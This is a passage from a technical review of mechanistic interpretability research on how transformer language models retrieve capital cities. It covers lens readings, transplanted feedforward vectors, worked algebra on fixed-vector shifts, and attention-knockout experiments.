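with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer, trained to make the reading match the model's final output as closely as possible. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) passes on a criticism from Anthropic's workspace paper: when a prompt involves an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer.

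This could easily happen with capitals. Suppose the state after layer 17 contains one direction for "Poland" and another that marks a question about capitals. The matrix A can map the second direction onto the relation vector for "capital of". The lens then does the addition itself and displays "Warsaw" two layers before the model computes it. The plain lens has no trained parts that could do this, which is a reason to prefer it for separating argument formation from function application, at least in GPT-2.

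The newer Jacobian lens doesn't work better than the logit lens for this model. In a test described in the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, the logit lens did better at all 11 layers compared in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer, the Jacobian lens did better by one rank, 220 against 221.

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal, but lens readings sometimes agree with interventions. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to find the layer at which a model has moved the permitted answers to a multiple-choice question, such as A to D, to the top of its ranking. They then patched in the state from a different task, in which the permitted answers were "positive" and "negative". The model still chose among A to D when the state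 was patched in before about that layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was patched in later. In this case, the stages seen through the lens were also stages of the computation.

### Larger and newer models

Later studies of how processing changes with depth have mostly used ordinary text or mathematics rather than questions about capital cities. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, examined GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models on a million tokens of mixed text and proposed four stages. The first layers join fragments into words and names. The next layers, up to the middle of the model, build features while the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction. From the midpoint on, many neurons jointly promote likely next tokens, and the last layers suppress unlikely ones.

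Neurons that promote particular tokens are most common about 85% of the way through the model, close to where "Warsaw" becomes the top prediction in GPT-2 Medium. The suppression in the final layers also fits the late fall in probability that Lv and colleagues found. But these are averages over all kinds of tokens, and Lad and colleagues warn that factual recall may follow a different pattern.

They also deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy. The first layer was the main exception, and the last layer also mattered in some models. If facts behave like other text, no single layer is essential for turning a country into its capital. That fits the gradual change in logits better than the abrupt change of top token.

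*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) found a similar division in Llama 3.1 70B, with supporting results from Qwen 3. Around the middle of the network, the top five tokens under the logit lens begin to match the model's final top five. Later layers mostly strengthen what is already in the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps between the layers of a shallow and a deep Qwen model, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. This would explain why Merullo and colleagues saw their stages at similar proportions in networks of very different depth. However, most of the measurements come from ten mathematics problems.

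Gupta and colleagues studied factual questions in newer models, using the tuned lens to follow the correct answer through the layers. They included only questions that the model got right. One-token answers first surfaced at around layer 20 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 15 of 32 in Pythia-6.9B. The first token of longer answers surfaced at around layer 25 in both. In the earliest layers, the top token was usually a very common word, like the "A" and "The" read from GPT-2 Medium without an example.

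In Llama 3, as in GPT-2, the answer to a factual question appears in the later layers. It is less certain that the subject appears first, because Gupta and colleagues tracked only the answer, and the tuned lens might have hidden the subject even if they had looked for it. Of the models covered here, Llama-2-7B, from 2023, is the newest in which a switch from country to capital has been recorded. Its chat version goes through the same stages but ends with a 77% probability for the capital, compared with 29% for the base model.

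## Moving one feedforward output into other prompts

At layer 19 of GPT-2 Medium, the feedforward layer adds a vector that switches "Poland" to "Warsaw". The vector might have something to do with capitals in general, or it might simply promote "Warsaw", since either would produce the same switch. To test this, Merullo and colleagues added the vector, which they write as o_city (the city vector), to states that represent other countries.

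### The procedure

The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask GPT-2 Medium for the capital of Poland, with another country and its capital as a worked example, and save the output of feedforward layer 19.
2. Write a prompt that repeats three random words and a country, and stop just before the country would come again: "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free".
3. Run the model on this prompt, but replace the outputs of feedforward layers 18 to 23, the last six, with the saved vector.
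4. Apply the logit lens after each layer and compare the rank of "Beijing" with its rank in a normal run.

The repetition puts GPT-2 Medium in the right state without a question in the prompt. The model continues the pattern by copying, so "China" is the top token late in the network, as it would be at the end of argument formation.

Merullo and colleagues made two more vectors in the same way, one from a prompt for turning "brown" into "Brown" and one from a prompt for turning "abolish" into "abolished". They also tried each vector on a kind of word that its source prompt did not involve. They applied the city vector to US states, the uppercase vector to 100 words that are not colours, and the past-tense vector to 128 irregular verbs.

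### Results

In the example with China, "Beijing" rose to first place. Over all the prompts, the average ranks at the last layer changed as follows:

| Words | Rank of the answer, normal run | Rank with the vector | Prompts with no real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 10 | 3 | 37% |
| US states | 17 | 4 | 20% |
| Regular verbs | 7 | 3 | 19% |
| Irregular verbs | 6 | 3 | 22% |

Capitalised words started higher, at about fifth place, and the uppercase vector raised them almost every time. It had no real effect on 4% of colour words and 5% of other words. The target became the top token in 53.5% of uppercasing cases, 21.3% of world capital cases and 7.8% of past tense cases.

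The ranks are calculated from average reciprocal ranks, so a rank of 3 means an average of about 0.33. For countries, the capital ranked first in 21.3% of prompts, which contributes 0.21 to this average. The other prompts contribute the remaining 0.12, so their reciprocal ranks average about 0.15, equivalent to a rank between sixth and seventh. The past-tense vector reached a similar overall average with far fewer first places, so its targets must often have ranked just below first.

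Irregular verbs rose almost as much as regular ones, even though the vector came from "abolished", a regular verb. A vector that only promoted the ending "-ed" would not help "went" or "took".

The city vector doesn't seem to mainly promote "Warsaw" either. If it did, adding six copies should have made "Warsaw" the top token in most prompts. Merullo and colleagues don't report the rank of "Warsaw", but it can't have been first in the 21.3% of prompts where the right capital was first, and in the failures they describe, the top token was usually still the country. Since the same vector was added in every prompt, the choice of "Beijing" has to come from the state.

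That state already favoured "Beijing" somewhat. In normal runs, with nothing in the prompt about capitals, the right capital ranked about tenth on average among some 50,000 tokens, though this kind of average gives most weight to the best cases. The vector therefore often had to push the capital past only a few tokens.

### Where it failed

The transplant made no real difference for 37% of countries. Usually the country stayed the top prediction, and sometimes an unrelated city replaced it, as when the model gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia. The transplant succeeded completely for 21.3% of countries. For the remaining 42% or so, it had some effect but did not make the capital the top prediction.

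Merullo and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 Medium never learned a strong link between some countries and their capitals, especially for countries that rarely appear in its training text. The lower failure rate for US states fits this explanation. A better test would compare the failure rate for capitals the model gives correctly when asked with the rate for capitals it gets wrong, but the paper doesn't report these rates separately. This makes the 21.3% figure hard to interpret, since no vector could bring out a capital the model doesn't know.

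The way the model splits words also causes errors. The word "purple" is one token, but "Purple" is two, "Pur" and "ple". The uppercase vector would therefore have to turn "purple" into "Pur", a fragment that also begins many other words. Merullo and colleagues compared 100 words whose capitalised form is a single token with 100 whose capitalised form is several. After the transplant, the model gave the capitalised form a lower probability for the words that split into several tokens.

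### One layer instead of six

Replacing the output of only one feedforward layer also raised the target, but not to first place. The average gain was about the same whichever of the six layers received the vector. Merullo and colleagues take this as evidence that these layers work in the same space and that the model normally makes several similar additions in a row. The gradual change in the logits for Poland supports the claim about repeated additions, but the similar gains add little evidence for it. A vector added at layer 18 stays in the residual stream, so it contributes the same term to the final sum as it would if added at layer 23. The gains would differ only if the layers in between reacted strongly to the vector, or if the outputs it replaced differed greatly in importance.

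Using six copies also makes the intervention stronger than anything known to happen in the original run, where layer 19 added this vector once. The neighbouring layers may have added similar vectors, but the experiment doesn't measure them.

### Adding and subtracting the uppercase vector

If adding a vector capitalises a word, subtracting it might do the reverse. Merullo and colleagues tested this on the questions about coloured objects, where the answer is "Brown" in one version and "brown" in another.

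In the version that needs a capital letter, the intact model answered 41% of questions correctly. Removing the top third of its feedforward layers cut this to 4.5%, and adding the uppercase vector in their place raised it to 29.5%. One fixed vector therefore recovered most of the accuracy lost by removing eight layers. Subtracting the vector instead reduced accuracy to zero.

A score of zero could mean that subtraction turned "Brown" into "brown", or that it simply damaged the state. The lowercase version is a better test, because a vector that only removes capitals should do no harm there. Both adding and subtracting lowered accuracy on this version, though subtracting lowered it less, as expected. Merullo and colleagues suggest, without testing this, that the lowercase version doesn't need the late feedforward layers, so any vector put in their place interferes. They also report that subtraction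 lowercases words much as addition capitalises them, but these accuracy figures support that only indirectly.

### Questions without a worked example

With no example before the question, the first token of GPT-2 Medium's answer was the capital for only 5.6% of countries. Replacing the feedforward outputs in layers 19 to 23 with the city vector raised this to 33.0%. On past-tense prompts, the same kind of replacement improved accuracy by only about 4.2%, perhaps because the form of the answer is already clear from those prompts.

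The gain for capitals is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question already asks for a capital and the model may need only a push towards answering with a bare city name instead of a sentence. Removing the normal outputs could also help, since the transplant covers layer 23, where "The" displaced "Poland" in the layer readings for this kind of prompt.

### Weaker results in GPT-J

Merullo and colleagues repeated the random-word test on the 28-layer GPT-J, taking the vectors from the same source prompts. Uppercasing again worked well, with an average reciprocal rank of up to roughly 0.8. The average stayed near or below 0.20 for the past tense, equivalent to fifth place, and near or below 0.12 for capital cities, equivalent to about eighth. Merullo and colleagues call the effect for capital cities very weakly positive.

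They consider two explanations. GPT-J may solve these two tasks in a less general way than GPT-2 Medium, or they may have chosen the wrong layers. The second is plausible because they found the settings for GPT-2 Medium by manual analysis and say the layers have to suit the model. But that manual analysis also means that the stronger result comes from the model they tuned the method for.

Some vectors do transfer between prompts in GPT-J. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes vectors built by summing the average outputs of about ten attention heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies such vectors in GPT-J and Gemma-2-2B on tasks that include capitals.

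### Missing controls

On the random-word prompts, Merullo and colleagues compared the transplant only with the unmodified model. The transplant adds the city vector and also removes whatever six feedforward layers would normally have added, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

The deletion could favor either "China" or "Beijing". Geva and colleagues found that the last two feedforward layers of GPT-2 give the leading token strong negative scores, so deleting their outputs should help "China" stay in front. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer pushes the state towards an average of the whole vocabulary, so deleting its output could help "Beijing" climb past common words. Running the same prompts with the six outputs set to zero, or to their averages over ordinary text, would measure the combined effect.

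Two other results make it unlikely that deletion explains everything. In the questions about coloured objects, deletion alone gave 4.5% and the uppercase vector gave 29.5%, though uppercasing was the easiest of the three tasks throughout. Replacing a single layer, which leaves the other five working normally, still raised the right capital.

A second useful control would be a vector from another task. If the past-tense vector also lifted "Beijing" in the China prompt, the gain would have little to do with capitals. This could happen because "Beijing" starts near the top, so any vector that pulled down "China" and the random words would lift it. A random vector of the same length would be a simpler check. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses* that random vectors can have large effects, citing earlier work in which random vectors shifted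 a model's predictions more than vectors built to steer it did.

Their own study includes such controls, although it moves information about subjects rather than relations. They recorded how a model's internal states change when a question names a different entity, such as the software JDeveloper instead of SLIB. They then added this change to the model's states for another question about SLIB and compared the resulting shift in answer scores with the shift from actually changing the name. They also compared this method with predicting no change, with adding the change recorded for some other replacement and, in one set of tests, with random changes.

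When the changes came from a question about another relation, the method's error was 45% lower than the error from predicting no change on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 49% lower on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 22% lower at first, but 58% to 68% lower after Chen and colleagues restored the special token that normally begins every input. Because one token made such a large difference, there is reason to test more than one source prompt. Merullo and colleagues, however, took each vector they moved from a single prompt.

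The experiment on GPT-2 Medium still shows, as the lens readings could not, that an output recorded once for one country can raise the matching capitals of other countries in the model's predictions, even in text that never mentions capitals. It doesn't show that the model adds the same vector for those countries when asked about them.

### How similar the outputs are across countries

One could measure this directly by recording the layer's output m for many countries and computing

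shared fraction = |m̄|² / (average of |m|²)

where m̄ is the average output and the bars denote length. The fraction is 1 if the output is identical for every country and close to 0 if the outputs point in many unrelated directions. For example, outputs of (−1, 3, 0) for Poland and (−1, 2, 1) for China have the average (−1, 2.5, 0.5), and the shared fraction is 7.5 / 8, or 94%.

A high value alone wouldn't be enough, because a layer may add some of the same vector to every prompt. One would first have to subtract the layer's average output on unrelated prompts. No one appears to have published such a measurement for GPT-2 Medium or for a newer model.

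The closest substitute for moving an output between prompts is a regression by Lv and colleagues, which splits the feedforward outputs of GPT-2 Small into a constant part and rescaled inputs. When they replaced the real outputs with this approximation, the capital's average logit changed by only 0.07, from about 13.1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement was 0.21, where 0 means identical.

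So on these prompts, the feedforward layers of GPT-2 Small needed no separate entry for each country beyond what the regression captures. But the rescaled inputs differ between countries, and Lv and colleagues don't report how much of the output is constant. This kind of regression also produces a constant term even when the outputs vary widely, because the constant absorbs their average. The test covered only 15 countries, all in the data used for the fit, although Lv and colleagues did cross-validate the regression.

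### Related experiments on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the transplant on a model newer than GPT-J. Lv and colleagues included Llama-2-7B in their layer readings but did not move a feedforward output into an unrelated prompt.

Wang, Whyte and Xu (2024), in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, ran a related experiment on Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. They copied the whole state at the final position, rather than one layer's output, from a donor prompt into a receiving prompt. They overwrote the receiving prompt's states from the first layer up to a chosen layer, then let the rest of the network run. For example, the donor prompt might ask for the capital of France and the receiving prompt for the currency of Japan. An answer of "Tokyo" would mean that only the relation had moved, and "Paris" would mean that the donor's country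 had moved too.

| Last layer overwritten | Capital of the receiving country | Capital of the donor country |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0% | 0% |
| 5–8 | 7.5% | 0% |
| 9–17 | 88.3% | 3.5% |
| 18–32 | 3.3% | 94.1% |

So the middle layers of Mistral-7B represent the relation at the final position before the subject has much influence there. Results were similar for relations in which many subjects share an answer, such as countries and their official languages, with 85.5% in the middle range.

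Late states fail in this test because they already contain the original prompt's answer, which also explains why the GPT-2 experiment moved only the feedforward output. The whole GPT-2 state after layer 19 already reads as "Warsaw", so moving all of it would presumably carry "Warsaw" into the new prompt, whereas moving the feedforward output alone allowed the model to answer "Beijing". The Mistral result doesn't confirm the GPT-2 result, because a state moved in the middle of the network can act as an instruction that about 15 later layers carry out with all their attention heads and feedforward layers. The success rate of 88.3% therefore doesn't show that adding a vector completes the lookup.

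Unlike the earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues' experiment varied the source prompt. They extracted the middle-layer states for a relation from prompts about different subjects and inserted them into prompts that contained only a subject, such as "Given France,". Accuracy was fairly stable whichever subject the states came from, and for most relations it was close to the accuracy on a full question. States for the same relation taken from different subjects are therefore at least interchangeable in their effect, in both Mistral-7B and the chat version of Llama-2-7B.

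Evidence from larger models is correlational for the most part. Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, gave six models five worked examples per prompt and tried to predict the state at each answer from the states at the query word and the separator after it. They fitted

a = αq + βs + γ

along each of 30 main directions of variation, where a, q and s are the coordinates of the answer, query and separator, and γ is a constant. For countries and capitals, the best three fits explained between 89% of the variation (in OLMo 2 32B) and 99% (in Pythia 12B), with 92% in Gemma 3 27B. After the answers were shuffled, the fits explained 1% to 2%.

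These figures describe only the best directions, and a good fit doesn't show which component did the addition. When Lee and Vijayan disturbed the last separator's state along the best three directions, Gemma 3 27B gave a different answer to 72% of capital questions, and to none when they disturbed the worst three. The best directions therefore affect the answer, but because the test counted any change, it can't show that a given vector leads to the right answer.

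Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, speculate that the city vector may be the same as the difference between a capital and its country in a transformed version of Llama-2-7B's states, but they did not test this by transplanting feedforward outputs. Model families also differ, which is another reason for caution. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early feedforward layers did the most harm to factual predictions in most GPT models and in Llama 3.1 8B, while early attention layers played the central role in Llama 3.2 3B and most Qwen models.

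## What adding a fixed vector can and cannot do

In GPT-2 Medium, adding a vector recorded from a question about Poland also raised "Beijing" in a prompt about China. A little algebra shows how the same vector can work for both countries and what the state must already contain.

### The same shift for every country

Let h be the state at the final position just before the addition, o a vector that is the same for every country, and e_w the unembedding vector of token w. Ignoring layer normalisation and any later layers, the logit of w changes from e_w · h to

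e_w · (h + o) = e_w · h + e_w · o

Only the first term depends on the country. The score of "Warsaw" therefore changes by the same amount whether the question is about Poland, China or Peru. The gap between "Warsaw" and "Beijing" becomes

(e_Warsaw − e_Beijing) · h + (e_Warsaw − e_Beijing) · o

and its second term is again a constant. If the constant is 0.5, "Warsaw" gains 0.5 on "Beijing" in every prompt, which helps with Poland and hurts equally with China.

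A fixed vector can still raise the scores of all capitals and lower the scores of all countries. It can also correct a bias that every state shares. If the score for "London" is 3 points too high in every state, a vector that lowers it by 3 removes the bias. But a fixed vector can't supply the information that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so h has to contain it.

This requirement can be made exact. Write d for the constant in the gap. To get both countries right, the model needs

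(e_Warsaw − e_Beijing) · h_Poland > −d > (e_Warsaw − e_Beijing) · h_China

So adding the same vector o can give the right capital for both countries only if the state for Poland already favours "Warsaw" over "Beijing" more than the state for China does.

Adding the same vector to the states for "hot" and "cold" can produce the opposite of each word only if the state for "hot" already favours "cold" more than the state for "cold" does. When each state favours its own word, the reverse is true, so no fixed vector can give both answers.

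### A worked example

Suppose again that vectors have three entries. The first is −1 for countries and 1 for capitals. The second marks words connected with Poland, and the third marks words connected with China. Let the state for each country be its token vector, and let o be (2, 0, 0).

| Token | Vector | Poland, before | Poland, after | China, before | China, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | (−1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
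| Warsaw | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| China | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Beijing | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The vector adds 2 to the scores of both capitals and subtracts 2 from the scores of both countries. In the question about Poland, "Warsaw" leads "Beijing" by 1 both before and after the addition. That lead comes from the second entry of the state, which the vector doesn't change.

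Before the addition, "Warsaw" scores lower than "China", which is unrelated to the question. This doesn't matter, because a fixed vector's success depends on how the right capital ranks among capitals. Merullo and colleagues report its rank only among all tokens, but its rank among capitals would show more directly how often a fixed vector could succeed.

We now extend the example to Armenia and Yerevan, with a fourth entry that marks Armenia but not its capital. "Armenia" is (−1, 0, 0, 1), "Yerevan" is (1, 0, 0, 0), and the other tokens have 0 in the new entry. With the state (−1, 0, 0, 1), "Armenia" scores 2, the other countries 1 and all three capitals −1. After adding the fixed vector, "Armenia" scores 0, the other countries −1, and "Warsaw", "Beijing" and "Yerevan" tie at 1.

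A logit lens would show "Armenia" clearly in first place here, which would look like perfect argument formation. A country can therefore be the top token even when the state contains nothing that identifies its capital. Adding more copies of o raises all three capitals equally, so they stay tied. In a real model, small accidental differences would break the tie, and an arbitrary capital would win. The transplant that gave Vienna as the capital of Armenia looks like this kind of failure.

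The same weak link can also leave the country with the highest score, which was the more common failure. If we replace o with a shorter vector, (1.2, 0, 0, 0), "Warsaw" scores 1.2 and "Poland" 0.8, but "Yerevan" scores only 0.2 and "Armenia" 0.8. We would expect both kinds of failure if GPT-2 Medium links some countries only weakly to their capitals, as Merullo and colleagues suspect.

### What layer normalisation changes

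Apart from learned constants, the normalisation before the unembedding divides every logit by the same number, so it doesn't help a fixed vector pick the right capital. But that number depends on h, so adding the vector no longer changes the gap between two capitals' logits by exactly the same amount in every prompt.

The input to each layer is also normalised. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) points out that this prevents a change in the input's scale from changing the output's scale. Suppose the state for Poland is three times as long, (−3, 3, 0). The feedforward layer receives a rescaled copy, so it would still add about (2, 0, 0). "Poland" then scores 4 and "Warsaw" 2. A vector that is long enough in one prompt can therefore be too short in another.

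### What later layers can add

The algebra covers only the direct effect of o on the logits. A later layer takes h + o as input and can respond to the sum in a way it would not respond to h or o alone.

For instance, a neuron in a later layer might add the first and fourth entries of the state, subtract 1.5, and output zero if the result is negative. For Armenia, the result is −1 + 1 − 1.5 = −1.5 before the fixed vector is added and 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 afterwards, so the addition activates the neuron. For Poland, the neuron stays inactive in both cases. If the neuron's output vector promotes "Yerevan", it breaks the tie. A fixed vector can therefore lead to the right answer even when the state didn't favour it, but in that case the later neuron stores the fact and the vector only activates that neuron.

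In the random-word experiment, feedforward layers could not have done this, because the transplant overwrote the outputs of the last six. But the attention heads in layers 19 to 23 still worked normally, so a head could have responded to the city vector by retrieving information about Beijing from the earlier mentions of "China". The right capital must have come from either the existing state or these heads, and the experiment doesn't show which.

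Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example of how much later layers can matter. It describes two features, which are units of a separately trained network that stands in for a model's feedforward neurons. Both features came from similar middle layers, directly promoted words for "green", and were active when the model was asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting the first changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the second had no effect, because that feature mainly fed later features for numerical colour codes. When the model was asked for the code for green, inhibiting the second feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

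Anthropic then gave a language model ten groups of three to five similar features and had it guess which features in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, the guesses scored 0.457 when the model saw only texts that activate each feature. Adding the tokens that each feature directly promotes improved the score only slightly, to 0.446, while adding its connections to later features improved it more, to 0.381. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary, but they suggest that e_w · o is a poor guide to the effect of a vector in the middle of a network. It should be a better guide at layer 19 of 24, where only four layers remain.

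### Fixed vectors compared with state-dependent ones

If no layers follow the addition, the limit should appear in full. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, ran a test of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B, using eight classification tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. They measured how 30 worked examples in the prompt change the model's final state. They then left out the examples and added an estimate of that change just before the unembedding:

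| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No examples, nothing added | 63.5% |
| The same vector for every text | 55.7% |
| A linear function of the state | 75.2% |
| A small neural network applied to the state | 77.7% |
| Examples in the prompt | 82.7% |

Adding the fixed vector did worse than adding nothing, but the test excludes what a fixed vector does best, which is to raise all the permitted labels together. Kwon and colleagues compare only those labels with one another, so raising them all gains nothing. The vector can only shift the balance between "positive" and "negative" by the same amount for every review. A question about capitals suits a fixed vector better, because much of the task is to rank a city above a country.

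Hernandez and colleagues compared the two kinds of update on factual relations in GPT-J. They took the state s at the last token of the subject, partway through the network, and tried to predict the final state from which the model produces its answer. One method, based partly on the work of Merullo and colleagues, was a translation, s + b, with b averaged over several examples. The other was Ws + b, where W is a matrix estimated for each relation. With the matrix, the prediction agreed with the model for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the 47 relations. The translation matched the model's answers much less often.

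A matrix can turn the entry that marks Armenia into one that favours "Yerevan", which a fixed vector can't do. However, this comparison covers everything from the subject's own token to the output, including the transfer by attention, so it shows only that a fixed vector is a poor summary of the whole process. A feedforward layer could still add a fixed vector near the end, once other components have moved the right information into place.

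A fixed vector can do more when many layers follow it. In *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, Jhingran (2026) trained one vector per task and added it halfway through GPT-2 Large, at the final position of a prompt with a single word and no examples. Jhingran compared this with a small network that computed a different update for each word. None of the test pairs appeared in training.

| Task | Fixed vector | State-dependent update | Ten examples in the prompt |
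|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 65% | 82% | 82% |
| Past to present tense | 62% | 89% | 18% |
| Singular to plural | 45% | 41% | 67% |
| Opposites | 42% | 30% | 70% |

The fixed vector can't have stored answers for words it was never trained on, so GPT-2's own layers must have supplied them. This includes the answers behind the 42% score on opposites, which a fixed vector could hardly reach by its direct effect alone.

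Jhingran concludes that an added update can trigger an ability the model already has, but can't store a table of pairs that the model lacks. The results on opposites only weakly support the second claim, because GPT-2 Large got 70% right with ten examples. This means it has stored most of these pairs, and the updates failed to bring them out. The tasks did not include capitals, which are arbitrary pairs like opposites but are easier for a fixed vector because they run in only one direction.

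Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, derive a stricter limit for a different procedure. They study vectors that replace the state at the final token of a prompt, and argue that later attention layers use such a vector like a single worked example (x, y). In their simplified model, the prediction for a new word q is proportional to

y (x · q)

This vector always points along y, whatever the word, and only its length changes. It therefore can't produce a mapping that needs a different answer for each word, and Dong and colleagues confirmed such failures in real language models. The limit doesn't directly apply when GPT-2 Medium recalls capitals, because there the layer adds o to h instead of replacing h, and h still identifies the particular country.

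### Exact translation and class promotion

There are two ways to understand the step from "Poland" to "Warsaw". In exact translation, adding o to the state h gives h + o = y, where y is the state that represents the answer. In class promotion, o raises the score of every capital without favouring the correct one. In the worked example, the same vector does both, moving the state for Poland exactly onto the vector of "Warsaw" and adding 2 to each capital's score.

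The two come apart when subjects share an answer. Argentina and Mexico both have Spanish. Under exact translation,

h_Argentina + o = y = h_Mexico + o

so h_Argentina = h_Mexico. The model would have to remove every difference between the two countries from the final position before it adds the vector. Otherwise it would need a different vector for each.

Class promotion does not have this problem. Let "Spanish" be (1, 1, 0, 0) and "Portuguese" be (1, 0, 1, 0), and let the fourth entry distinguish countries that speak the same language. The state for Argentina is (−1, 1, 0, 1) and the state for Mexico is (−1, 1, 0, −1). Adding (2, 0, 0, 0) to either state gives "Spanish" a score of 2 and "Portuguese" a score of 1, and the two states remain different. If the state for Brazil is (−1, 0, 1, 0), adding the same vector gives "Portuguese" the higher score.

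If the layer performs exact translation, a single vector should therefore fail on official languages unless the countries' hidden states coincide. If it performs class promotion, a vector recorded for Argentina should also work for Mexico and even for Brazil, as long as each country's hidden state already ranks the right language above the others.

Merullo and colleagues inferred from lens readings that the mechanism is limited to one-to-one relations, as one would expect of exact translation. But those readings can't rule out class promotion, which doesn't require the country to rank first. A better test would be to record the feedforward output for a question about Argentina's language and add it to a random-word prompt about Brazil.

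The transplant for capitals fits class promotion better than exact translation. It used six copies of the city vector, and six copies of an exact translation should overshoot badly. In the worked example, the state for China becomes (11, 0, 1), which is far from the vector of "Beijing", but "Beijing" still scores highest, with 12 to 11 for "Warsaw". The real experiment is less conclusive, because some of the outputs that the city vector replaced may have been similar to it.

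A model also does not need exact translation to answer correctly, because the right token only has to score highest. Chughtai and colleagues measured class promotion by feedforward layers in Pythia-2.8B. A formal model of training also produces the geometry of the worked example, in which one direction represents the kind of word and others represent the particular pair.

### "Say a capital" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

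*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence for class promotion in a newer model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trained a network with 30 million features to stand in for the model's feedforward layers. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin".

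*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* groups several of the active features under the label "say a capital" because they promote capitals in general. One feature promotes a range of US state capitals. Another promotes the capitals of countries more strongly, but is most active in lists of US states and their capitals. A third has unrelated words as its top tokens, but the researchers included it because it often becomes active just before a capital such as Paris, Warsaw or Canberra.

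These features and a separate group that represents Texas together raise "Austin". In the worked example's terms, "say a capital" supplies the first entry and Texas one of the others. Both groups act on the output directly, as in the fixed-shift algebra, but they also activate a third group, "say Austin", which promotes that one city. So Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to combine promoting a class with a later response specific to the answer.

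Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model. When they inhibited the "say a capital" group, the model's completions were not capitals. When they inhibited the features for Dallas, "say a capital" stayed largely unchanged and the model named other state capitals, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. This resembles the tie in the Armenia example, where the hidden state favors capitals but doesn't indicate which one.

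The first of these results follows partly from the method. To inhibit a group, the researchers set its features to a negative multiple of their normal activity, which pushes against capitals instead of just removing the support for them. The stand-in network only approximates the model, and the researchers say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also grouped the features by hand, combining several that prefer different kinds of capital. The study therefore supports the claim that the features promote capitals as a class, but it doesn't establish that the model adds one fixed vector for every state and country.

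## Subject enrichment by early feedforward layers and extraction by attention

For a fixed vector to produce "Warsaw", attention must first bring information about Poland to the final position. In their 2023 paper, Geva and colleagues describe this transfer in three steps:

1. In subject enrichment, early feedforward layers add many facts about the subject to the state at its last token.
2. Attention brings information about the relation to the final position.
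3. In attribute extraction, attention heads at the final position fetch the requested fact from the subject's state.

They tested this account on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and on GPT-J. The queries came from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual statements that stop just before the answer, as in "Beats Music is owned by". They kept only the queries that each model answered correctly, which left 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J.

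### Blocking attention to the subject

An attention head scores each position it can read, and softmax converts the scores into weights. Setting a position's score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so the head reads nothing from that position. Geva and colleagues call this attention knockout. They used it to stop the final position from reading chosen tokens in a window of nine consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J, and moved the window through the network.

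Blocking attention from the final position to the subject's tokens in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final position therefore takes in the relation first and the subject later. The subject's information arrived in the same layers whether the subject came before or after the relation, but the effect of blocking the relation was more spread out when the relation came first.

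The 60% figure is partly due to these models' heavy dependence on the first token of a text, whatever it is, because the subject comes first in many queries. When Geva and colleagues left the first position readable, blocking the rest of the subject cut the probability by at most 40%. The 40% figure may be too low, because a one-token subject at the start of the sentence then stays fully readable.

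Within the subject, the last token matters most. GPT-2 splits "Pietro Mennea" into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", and only "nea" can attend to the whole name. The prediction usually stayed the same when the final position could attend to only the last token of the subject. Blocking attention to a set of tokens that included the last one typically reduced the answer's probability by between half and all of its value.

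Attention knockout only tests whether the final position reads directly from the subject. Information about Beats Music could first move to "owned" and then to the final position, and blocking attention to the subject in later layers would not stop it.

### What the subject's last token contains

To find out what the final position could read from the subject, Geva and colleagues needed a way to count facts in a vector. They defined the attributes rate as follows. For each subject, they retrieved up to 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a keyword search, kept those that mention the subject by its exact name, and split them into tokens. After they removed duplicates, common words and very short fragments, about 1,150 tokens remained per subject in the GPT-2 XL sample. They then applied the logit lens to the state at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens:

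attributes rate = (top 50 tokens that occur in the subject's list) / 50

If 20 of the 50 are on the list, the rate is 40%. For 50 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, the rate would be about 2%.

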